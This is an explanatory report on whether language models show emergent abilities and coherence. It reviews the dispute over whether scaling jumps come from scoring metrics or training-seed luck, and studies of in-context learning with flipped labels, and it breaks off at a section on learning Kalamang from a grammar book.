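# Emergent Learning and Coherence in Recent Language Models, and How to Evaluate the Gains

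## What is claimed when a model is said to have emergent learning or coherence?

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Since 2020 researchers have reported that such models can pick up a task from a few examples typed into them, and that newer models stay more consistent than older ones over long documents, long jobs and sets of related judgements. These reports use the words "emergent" and "coherent", each of which has several meanings, so a claim can have good evidence under one meaning and none under another.

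### Training and prompting

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. In Barolo's example, a model might give 8% to "participants" after "The study found that", 6% to "women", and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens.

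Pre-training, the first stage, consists of making such predictions over trillions of tokens of existing text and correcting the network as it goes. The size of the error is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. If that token was "participants", the loss at this position is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. A model that had given the word 50% would have a loss of about 0.7. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states the aim of pre-training in these terms, as finding the weights θ that minimise

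L(θ) = − average of log p_θ(next token | tokens so far)

over the training text. The weights are the adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model, that fix how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Nobody writes in the rules of grammar by hand. An algorithm adjusts the weights, and developers find out afterwards what the network can do, a point that CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in its explainer on emergence.

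Pre-training yields a base model, which only continues text. If given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, gives the usual order of the stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. Next, preference tuning trains it on pairs of its own answers and people's choices between them. Last, reinforcement learning trains it on problems whose outcome a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests.

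Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model that doesn't write out the steps answers "sugar cube" and then explains away what doesn't fit. A reasoning model considers a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and settles on the coffee bean. According to the same report, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from size alone.

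So far "learning" has meant a change in the weights. In in-context learning, the weights stay the same, and the model does a task better because of examples or information in its prompt, the text it receives. OpenAI's GPT-3 was the first well-known case. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested it with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with an instruction and one worked example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). GPT-3's accuracy on TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. In another test, it had to use a made-up word, "farduddle", in a sentence, given only the definition (to jump up and down really fast) and one earlier example with a different made-up word. It wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "these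 crazy farduddles".

The "farduddle" example is weaker evidence than it seems that GPT-3 learned anything from its prompt. Brown and colleagues describe a spectrum from recognising a task seen in training to learning a new skill from scratch, and they could not tell where GPT-3 fell on it. They thought that using invented words and unscrambling letters were plausibly new learning, but that translation was not, because a model can only have learned French in pre-training. A later model with better few-shot scores may therefore be better at learning from its prompt, or it may just recognise more tasks.

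### Senses of "emergent"

Researchers who study complex systems call the behaviour of a whole emergent when it is hard to work out from the parts, as with an ant colony and its ants. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) adapted this idea from a blog post by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, which drew on the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". They define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They measured size mainly by the amount of computation used in training and the number of weights. On a graph of score against scale, an emergent ability appears as a flat stretch near chance followed by a steep climb.

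Three-digit addition is the standard example of an emergent ability. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues, however, say that three-digit addition and subtraction emerge in GPT-3 at 13 billion weights. Even in this example, then, the model size at which the ability counts as emergent depends on the accuracy required.

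The definition is also looser than intended. CSET observes that its wording leaves out suddenness and unpredictability, though the rest of the paper makes clear that both matter. Under that wording, professional basketball players' skills would count as emergent because the players lacked them at age five, even though they developed them gradually. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) raises the converse problem that an ability can appear abruptly under pass-or-fail scoring but gradually under a finer measure. Whether the jumps are real is a separate dispute, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents both the 2022 definition and the objection.

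Krakauer and colleagues, whose backgrounds are in complexity science and neuroscience, found that researchers use "emergent" to make three different claims. Some mean that an ability improves abruptly with scale. Others mean that nobody specifically trained the model for the ability. Still others mean that predicting tokens has produced a "world model", a structure inside the network that represents whatever the text is about.

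An ability is sometimes called emergent because nobody trained the model for it. This sense covers skill with numbers, analogies and legal reasoning, and is arguably too broad. People design only the simple layout of a neural network and its training algorithm, so on CSET's account every ability of such a network is emergent. The claim that nobody trained a model for an ability is also hard to check, because it depends on what the training text contained. After training GPT-3, Brown and colleagues discovered that the training text had included, in a different format, 132 problems from the Winograd test, which requires working out what a pronoun refers to. Krakauer and colleagues suspect more generally that the extent of the language data may have implicitly "programmed" models for tasks such as arithmetic.

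The best-known claim about internal structure concerns a small network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity, although it had never received the board as input. The finding did not depend on scale. Krakauer and colleagues treat it as a possible case of emergence, but caution that a later study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics" and that there was only weak evidence that the network's predictions depended on the representation.

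They would still keep the word for claims of this kind. They argue that a claim of emergence in a language model needs a simpler description of the model's internals that predicts its behaviour without tracking every weight, just as engineers can describe a fluid by its pressure and total mass without tracking individual molecules. A jump in scores does not provide such a description. A computer program may fail every test until a programmer adds the last missing loop, and then pass them all, but nobody would call that emergent.

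### Senses of "coherence"

"Coherence" covers at least four properties, and a model can have one without another.

Text is coherent when its sentences follow from one another and do not conflict. GPT-3 managed this in short passages. Readers asked whether a person or a machine had written one of its news articles were right only 12% of the time. Brown and colleagues report that over longer passages its writing repeated itself, lost coherence and sometimes contradicted earlier statements.

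A system conducts a long task steadily if, over hours or days, it keeps to the goal, keeps track of what it has finished and recovers from mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, lists fluent conversation in many languages among the things current systems do well, but also notes that simple errors can derail them in multi-step projects. A coding agent could write a coherent progress note about a repair it undid an hour earlier, even though its work is not coherent.

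A model's beliefs agree when its answers to related questions can all be true together. "Belief" here means what the answers commit the model to, with no assumption about an inner life. Suppose a model, in two separate conversations, puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of a dry day at 50%. Each reply would seem well written and sensible on its own, but the two chances should add up to 100%, not 120%. Beliefs that agree can still be false. A model might consistently say that Lima is north of Quito and Quito is south of Lima, even though Lima is actually south of Quito.

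A model's preferences are coherent when a single ranking could account for its choices. Suppose a second model has faultless probabilities but, when asked to choose between grants, prefers the clinic to the school, the school to the library, and the library to the clinic. No ranking yields those three choices, although every factual belief behind them may be correct. Conversely, a model might rank a thousand outcomes without any such cycle and still lose track of the task in a two-day programming job.

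### Larger models and later models

Wei and colleagues compared smaller models with larger ones. People discussing recent models usually compare earlier models with later ones, which broadens "emergent" to cover any ability that smaller or earlier models lack and larger or later ones have. This broader meaning matters because the two comparisons support different conclusions.

In a comparison across scale, one team trains models of different sizes in the same way. Brown and colleagues built eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million weights to 175 billion, and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as the models grew. They concluded that larger models are perhaps better at learning in context. This was close to a clean experiment, though settings such as the learning rate also changed with size. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026)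 put models of 5 million to 1 billion weights through one sequence of training on chess games, written-out reasoning and chess puzzles, and found that the loss after pre-training was a good predictor of performance after reinforcement learning. Using the same procedure for every model allows this inference, although the models are tiny by commercial standards.

When a comparison spans model generations, almost everything differs between the two releases. GPT-3 was a single network that could take in 2,048 tokens. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them. Its successor, GPT-5.4, handles around a million tokens and can search the web or operate a computer. Public documentation has also become thinner, so outsiders often cannot list the differences, let alone control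 for them. If GPT-5 succeeds where GPT-3 failed, the cause could be size, data, post-training, extra computation, tools or some mixture. The cause may not matter to a buyer or regulator who wants to know what today's systems can do, but anyone who says the ability emerged with scale has to show that scale was responsible.

Comparing models within one family can help explain a gain, as it did for the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with one worked example, did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues thought the reason might be the model's design or its training by next-token prediction. Google's PaLM, a model of the same broad design, later beat chance. That result alone would have explained little, since PaLM came from another company and was trained on other data. But Wei and colleagues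 could also compare different sizes of PaLM, and the version with 540 billion weights did significantly better than the one with 62 billion. That points to scale, although scale can mean several things, including the number of weights and the amount of training computation. DeepMind's Chinchilla had a quarter of the weights of its predecessor Gopher but used a similar amount of training computation, so which of the two counts as larger depends on the measure.

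### A score, an ability, a mechanism

Whatever the comparison, the conclusion may be one of three claims. One is a claim about a score, such as that accuracy on three-digit addition, the earlier example, rose from 8% to 80%. Supporting it requires the same questions, the same marking and comparable conditions for both models.

The claim that the larger model can add and the smaller one cannot is a claim about ability. This is harder to show because, as CSET points out, tests can generally establish that a capability is present but not that it is absent. The smaller model might have done far better with a different prompt or with room to write out its steps. A higher score may also reflect no new ability if the sums were in the training text.

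Some claims of emergence are about a mechanism, for example that the larger model contains a procedure for carrying digits that the smaller one lacks. No score can establish such a claim, because a network that had memorised enough sums would score just as well. Researchers have to find the procedure inside the network and show that interfering with it changes the answers in the expected way.

Claims about coherence can likewise be about a score, an ability or a mechanism. A higher score would mean fewer contradictions on a consistency test. The ability would be giving answers that agree with each other on questions unlike any in training. The mechanism would be something inside the network, perhaps a common store of information, that all those answers depend on.

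## Are the jumps real, or do they come from the scoring?

The case for sudden emergence rests largely on graphs published in 2022. The steep climb on these graphs may mean that larger models can do something smaller ones cannot. But the scoring method can also make gradual improvement look like a jump. Luck can do the same, because each point usually represents a single training run.

### The evidence of 2022

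Wei and colleagues brought together results from GPT-3, PaLM, Gopher, Chinchilla and LaMDA, another Google model family. They plotted scores against training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary sums a computer performs. These are some of the sizes at which scores left chance level:

| Task | Family | Weights | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
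| The same | LaMDA | 68 billion | 10²³ |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Working out directions such as north in a grid drawn in text | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |

Some techniques also helped only above a certain model size. Prompting LaMDA to write out its reasoning helped with maths word problems only from 68 billion weights, while training it to write out intermediate results helped with eight-digit addition from just 40 million weights.

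Four of the eight tasks in their main comparison came from BIG-bench, which *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2023) introduced as a collection of 204 tasks contributed by 450 authors at 132 institutions. *Beyond the Imitation Game* reports that tasks on which scores rose gradually commonly drew on knowledge or memorisation, while those with a "breakthrough" often involved several steps or components, or "brittle metrics". Researchers therefore suspected the scoring from early on.

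Wei and colleagues saw no clear trend in which types of BIG-bench task jump, after two of them sorted the tasks by hand. A relatively small share of the mathematical tasks jumped, and "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly while "modified arithmetic" did not. The share was highest for analogical reasoning, telling word senses apart, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding.

The graphs also have wide gaps between model sizes. Gopher came in four sizes, with 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion weights. Nobody can tell from those four points whether its TruthfulQA score jumped at a particular size or climbed steadily across the forty-fold gap between the last two. Size was also not the only thing that mattered. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-weight PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, scored close to chance. Wei and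 colleagues suggest better data and differences in design as possible reasons.

### How all-or-nothing marking makes a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from researchers' choice of metric, the rule that turns a model's output into a score.

Their argument starts from something that does change smoothly. As models grow, their average loss on text falls along a regular curve. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* recounts that Ganguli and colleagues found this in 2022, alongside abrupt changes on individual tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues write the loss per token for a model with N weights as

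loss = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so that the loss shrinks as N grows. Since the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token,

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which climbs smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If the tokens succeed or fail independently, the chance of a mark is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

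| Chance that each token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8 removes one wrong token in ten and adds 8 percentage points to the score. An equal improvement, from 0.8 to 0.9, adds 24 points.

A small test set makes the bend look even sharper. At p = 0.5, a model gets a ten-token answer right about once in a thousand attempts. On a 100-question test, it would have about a 90% chance of scoring exactly zero, and a researcher might conclude that it could not do the task at all.

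Multiple-choice marking has a different threshold. A model gets the mark if it gives the right option more probability than any other. A model that puts 33% on the right answer and 34% on a wrong one gets no marks, while a slightly better model that reverses those numbers gets full marks. But the average score jumps only if models pass this threshold on many questions at similar sizes.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't independent. A model that has learned the method for addition will tend to get all the digits right together. In the extreme case, where the tokens are either all right or all wrong, the chance of a correct answer is p and the bend disappears. The formula therefore shows how a jump *could* arise from steady progress, but finding out whether a given jump did requires looking at the models' outputs.

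### Changing the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues had outputs from GPT-3 in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights. After two worked examples, the models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under all-or-nothing marking, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer. Scored this way, the models improved steadily with size. When the researchers generated more questions, even the smallest model beat chance under the strict marking, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens.

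"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" relied mostly on published scores for its BIG-bench analysis. Its measure of emergence divides the total rise in a score by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes, so a flat line followed by one leap gets a high value. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In Jason Wei's hand-annotated list, exact match with the target text and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities. Part of that share may reflect how common the two metrics are, although BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways.

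"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" could also re-score LaMDA's outputs because they were public. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when the paper replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also deliberately produced jumps in image models by changing the scoring. Its authors knew of no earlier reports of jumps in such models. One experiment used networks that compress a photograph and rebuild it. The error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. Another used networks that name handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but a jump appeared when a short series counted as correct only if every character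 in it was right.

These experiments show that scoring alone can create a jump, but not that it created all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities, and they had no access to PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla. They also raise a statistical concern about the original claims. With some 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, there are about 88,000 combinations, and a few would probably show a jump by chance.

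### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Wei and colleagues had already re-scored three tasks with metrics that give credit for partly correct text, such as BLEU and ROUGE, and still saw jumps. But Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations show that BLEU and one version of ROUGE also drop sharply when the error per token rises only slightly, which weakens the evidence that the jumps are real.

In the other check, the probability that LaMDA gave to correct answers improved on six tasks at sizes where its score was still flat, as the critics would expect. On the multiple-choice tasks, however, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together as the models grew, and diverged only at about the size where accuracy rose. Until then, the models had not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is what these tasks test.

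Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this on a larger scale in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on a fixed mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them by pre-training loss instead of size. On 8 of 12 test sets, including TriviaQA, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam set called C-Eval, and the GSM8K maths word problems in English and in Chinese. On these four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about 11%, and then began to improve.

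Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores. A smaller model trained on enough text could therefore cross the threshold before a larger one trained on less, which fits PaLM's success at 62 billion weights. So a statement such as "this ability emerges at 70 billion weights" applies only to a particular training recipe.

Du and colleagues then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The turning point stayed where it was. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement doesn't show progress on the task. On four-option questions whose answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that always puts 100% on A has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), and one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. Neither model uses the questions. A fall from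 1.5 to 0.75 may only mean that a model has stopped favouring one letter, so real progress on the task starts below 0.75.

They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, only the largest LaMDA beat uniform guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smooth curves are much weaker evidence against emergence than they seemed.

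Still, Du and colleagues found that scores climb gradually past the threshold rather than leaping. Their result supports the claim that performance on the flat stretch doesn't predict the later improvement, but it offers little support for the claim that abilities arrive all at once. They tried continuous metrics only on the multiple-choice sets. Three BIG-bench tasks they also examined showed a turning point, but those results don't establish how it would look under every measure. The figure of 2.2 also doesn't carry over to other models, since the loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

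### Exact answers and forecasts

For many uses, an answer has to be entirely correct. A payment goes to the wrong account if even one of the ten digits in the account number is wrong. A rise from 3% to 60% in usable answers therefore matters even if the errors per token fell steadily. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, object to the change of metric on these grounds. A smoother metric doesn't explain why the exact-match score, the one people care about, suddenly rises.

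PassUntil keeps strict pass-or-fail scoring but measures success rates far more finely. A model attempts the same question repeatedly until it has passed a set number of times, usually once or twice. Its estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. A model that needs 40,000 attempts for two passes has a rate of 0.005%, where an ordinary test would record zero. Small models had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rose steadily with model size.

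This bears on another complaint about the mirage argument, that a curve which looks smooth afterwards isn't a forecast. Wei and colleagues had found that the loss improved early, but could not use this to predict where the score would take off. Du and colleagues' threshold becomes known only once some model has crossed it. Hu and colleagues made an actual prediction. They assumed that the success rate follows

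success rate = exp(−cN^(−a)),

which is the p^L formula with the length of the answer absorbed into the constant c. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

ln(−ln(success rate)) = ln c − a ln N.

So they could measure small models, fit the line and extend it. Before training a model with 2.4 billion weights, they predicted its score on a set of programming problems to within 0.05%.

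That is impressive for one task, but the series already included a model with 1.5 billion weights, so the prediction extended to a model less than twice that size. PassUntil also works only on tasks where guessing almost never succeeds. It cannot handle four-option questions, where a random answer is right a quarter of the time, so it doesn't address Du and colleagues' MMLU result. On some tasks, Hu and colleagues found that success rates accelerated faster than the formula allows. They suggest that several circuits inside the network may be responsible.

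### Variation between training runs

Models of the same size can perform differently because training involves chance, and the discussion so far has ignored this variation. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines the network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds therefore produce different models.

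To see how much this matters, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks on counting and addition, then tested them on longer examples than those in training. In the counting task, a network given "5, 9" had to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. They trained the networks on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on 60, with 250 seeds at each network size. For addition, they trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40, with 200 seeds per size. To make addition learnable, they had the networks write the answer backwards and added markers for the digit positions.

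At many model sizes, some runs handled the longer problems well, others did badly, and few landed in between. Tracking a single seed across sizes could therefore show almost any trend. On the counting task, one seed improved suddenly and another improved almost linearly, with the same data and training settings.

The most common result on addition jumped at a certain model size, much as in the 2022 graphs. The average over all runs rose more gradually. The share of runs that reached 20% accuracy and the average score among those runs also mostly rose more gradually.

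A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that the chance of success rises evenly over six model sizes:

| Model size | Chance of a successful run | Average score | Score of a typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 26% | 27.1% | 5% |
| 3 | 42% | 40.7% | 5% |
| 4 | 58% | 54.3% | 90% |
| 5 | 74% | 67.9% | 90% |
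| 6 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The average rises by 13.6 points at every step. The typical run goes from failure to success between sizes 3 and 4 only because the chance of success passes one half there.

A researcher who trains one model at each size sees neither column. If the runs are independent, there is about a 44% chance that the graph shows a single clean jump, and only a 15% chance that the jump falls between sizes 3 and 4. More than half the time, some larger model would fail where a smaller one had succeeded.

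Some thresholds are still real. Zhao and colleagues found that single-layer networks of every width they tried failed the longer counting problems, despite near-perfect results at the lengths used in training. Wei and colleagues had suggested that depth might matter because a task with several sequential steps may need a certain number of layers. On addition problems, a cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, which marks the minimum capacity. Most runs succeeded only at a larger size, so a graph of single runs would tend to put the threshold too high.

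Averages can also mislead. On the counting task, making the networks wider at first lowered the average score and later raised it. The average fell because a smaller proportion of runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept getting better throughout.

### Two clusters under a continuous loss

Exact-match scoring could also have produced the two clusters. To check, Zhao and colleagues averaged the loss on the worst token in each answer over the test set. This measure has no pass/fail threshold, and unlike an average over all tokens, it doesn't hide one fatal error among many correct digits. The addition runs still fell into clusters.

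They then turned to language models, using the 0.5-billion-weight and 1.5-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training such models from scratch many times would have cost too much. Instead they replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and went on training the whole model on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this with 80 different random starts for each mixture on the smaller model. (The main text gives the same number for the larger one, but an appendix gives 20.)

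With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the small models scored near zero. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another scoring 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. The larger model consistently scored around chance or better already at 10%.

The split at 10% remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the answers instead of accuracy. In a statistical test comparing the results with the closest single-peaked distribution, the probability of such a split arising by chance was below 0.1%. In some of the other mixtures, the loss showed clusters that weren't visible in the accuracy. Loss on the general training text formed a single smooth peak, so the runs weren't simply good or bad at everything.

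The two groups differed mainly in whether they had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, not in how much history or law they knew. Guessing at random among four options gives a score of about 25%, so a score near zero means that the model wasn't producing a valid choice. The random starts also affected only the top of the network, while everything below came from the same original training run. The experiment shows that real language models can split in this way, but it doesn't show how often full training runs would produce such a split.

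In a third set of experiments, on English grammar, the results split more cleanly. The networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the other gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On sentences where the rules differ, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Six-layer networks mostly scored 100%, but some consistently applied the wrong rule and scored 0%. When Zhao and colleagues varied the training sentences instead of the network size, even the average over 80 seeds jumped, so a gradual change in the odds of success doesn't account for every sudden rise.

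### What one run of a frontier model can show

Frontier models are expensive to train, so outsiders usually see only one run of each. If a new model scores far above its predecessor, it may really have an ability that the old one lacks. But the jump is weaker evidence of the cause, since the new model may have passed some minimum size, or both may be large enough and only the later run succeeded. Similarly, a failed run is weak evidence that a model is too small. At size 3 in the example above, the typical model fails the task even though 42% of models trained in the same way would pass.

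How much this matters for today's largest models is uncertain, because the largest model Zhao and colleagues trained had only 1.5 billion weights. In most of their experiments, larger models succeeded more reliably, so luck probably has little effect on abilities that a model family has had for several releases. It could have a large effect on abilities that have only just appeared, the ones people tend to call emergent.

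Running a benchmark many times on a released model shows how much that model's answers vary, but not how much its score depends on chance in training, because every answer comes from the same trained weights. Estimating the effect of chance requires training several models from different random seeds, which is currently affordable mainly for small models.

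## Do recent models learn better from what they are shown?

When GPT-3 did better with examples in its prompt, Brown and colleagues could not tell whether it had learned the task from them or had only recognised a task it knew from training. Later researchers designed tests to distinguish between these, mostly by showing a model something that its training text could not have contained or that contradicts that text. On most of these tests, larger models learn more from their prompts than smaller ones do. It is harder to say whether the models of 2026 learn better than those of 2024, because researchers have rarely run the same test on both.

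### Recognising a task and learning one

Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled review. A model could infer from the layout that it should judge the review's mood, and do so using what it already knows. It would often be right even if it ignored which label went with which review. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition. They use task learning to mean picking up the pairing of reviews and labels from the examples themselves.

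They tested GPT-3 and two families of models from Meta, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 classification datasets with three kinds of prompt. Some prompts had correct labels. Others had random labels, which reveal what the task is but not which label belongs with which input. In the rest, numbers such as 0 and 1 replaced the label words. These prompts had no instructions, and the numbers were reassigned for each one, so a model could learn what they meant only from the examples.

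With random labels, accuracy was about the same at every model size. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by around 10 points after eight examples. With numbers as labels, small models gained little from extra examples, while the largest improved steadily. After 16 examples, the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 and the 66-billion-weight OPT did as well with numbers as with the ordinary words. Accuracy rose less steeply on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might simply match 0 and 1 to "negative" and "positive", which would be a more advanced kind of recognition.

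Some evidence from inside the network supports the distinction between task recognition and task learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traced the two abilities to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Removing the recognition heads made recognition collapse, while removing the learning heads mainly lowered accuracy.

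Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, took private messages between two of them and asked models to identify who had written each one. All but one of the models did better than chance, and accuracy rose with model size. The models may well have seen other authorship tasks in training, but they could not have learned there how these two people write to each other.

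### Flipped labels

A harsher test gives the model examples that contradict what it learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the examples, so that good reviews were labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive". They showed the model 16 examples of each label, then asked about new cases and scored the answers against the original labels. A model that ignores the examples keeps its usual score. A model that normally scores 90% falls to 10% if it follows the reversal perfectly.

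When the labels in its examples were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, scored against the original labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, averaged over six tasks. The lowest score for Google's PaLM was 31%. No size of GPT-3 fell below chance, as if the examples had cancelled the labels' usual meaning without establishing the new one. Smaller models hardly changed their answers. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override earlier knowledge emerges with scale.

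The comparison across companies is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. GPT-3's largest version has 175 billion weights, yet Jerry Wei and colleagues classed it as "small" because it behaved like the small models. Classing a model by its behavior comes close to assuming the result. The PaLM models are easier to compare because they differ only in size.

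Post-training also mattered. When the labels in the examples were reversed, Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM tuned to follow instructions, never scored below chance against the original labels, so it was not following the reversal. But it learned meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" better than plain PaLM did, by 9.6 points for the smallest model. Instruction tuning had made the models better at learning new labels but also more likely to keep using the old ones. Further training on arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow a reversal, according to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023).

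Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models ignore reversed labels. They gave LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models as many examples as would fit in the prompt, and recorded the probability of each answer as well as whether it was right. Models of various sizes followed the reversal more often than chance. But they stayed less certain than with normal labels, and adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling the models about the reversal helped at first but then made no further difference. This suggests that examples in a prompt can't fully override what a model learned in training.

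Later results don't establish a minimum size for following reversed labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and reports that they overrode the usual meaning of a label "exactly zero" times. That figure is uninformative because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed label, which is impossible on a two-way question. A more useful measure is how often a model followed the examples, which for an 8-billion-weight Llama on film reviews was about 52%, close to chance. But Krishna Kumar used at most eight examples, while Jerry Wei and colleagues used 32 for a two-way task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) describes models with only 1.2 or 1.3 billion weights that did learn reversed labels, on tasks where the answer depended on a passage in the prompt.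 The size at which a model appears able to follow a reversal therefore depends on the task and the number of examples.

There is also a less flattering reading of the size trend. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, found the same trend in Llama models and explain it with a simplified network that learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples. The inputs vary along several directions, which Shi and colleagues rank by how much variation each contains. A network of capacity r gives direction i the weight

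N / ((N + 1)λᵢ + T) if i ≤ r, and 0 otherwise,

where N is the number of examples in each training prompt, λᵢ is the variation along direction i and T is the total variation. A small network therefore ignores the minor directions, along with any noise in them. A large one uses them all and lets the noise in.

A model that follows a complete reversal of labels has learned something from its prompt, because the reversal is a consistent rule rather than noise. But this sensitivity to the prompt would also make the model easier to mislead with a prompt full of mistakes. Jerry Wei and colleagues count the sensitivity as an ability, while Shi and colleagues describe it as being easily distracted, and both descriptions could be right. The models in all these experiments predate 2026.

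### A language from a grammar book

Kalamang is a little-documented language of Indonesia with almost no presence on the web. Tanzer and colleagues introduced a test, Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model has to translate Kalamang using a grammar, a word list and 375 translated sentences. Early results looked like a clear case of learning from a prompt, because the models could barely translate the language without these materials.

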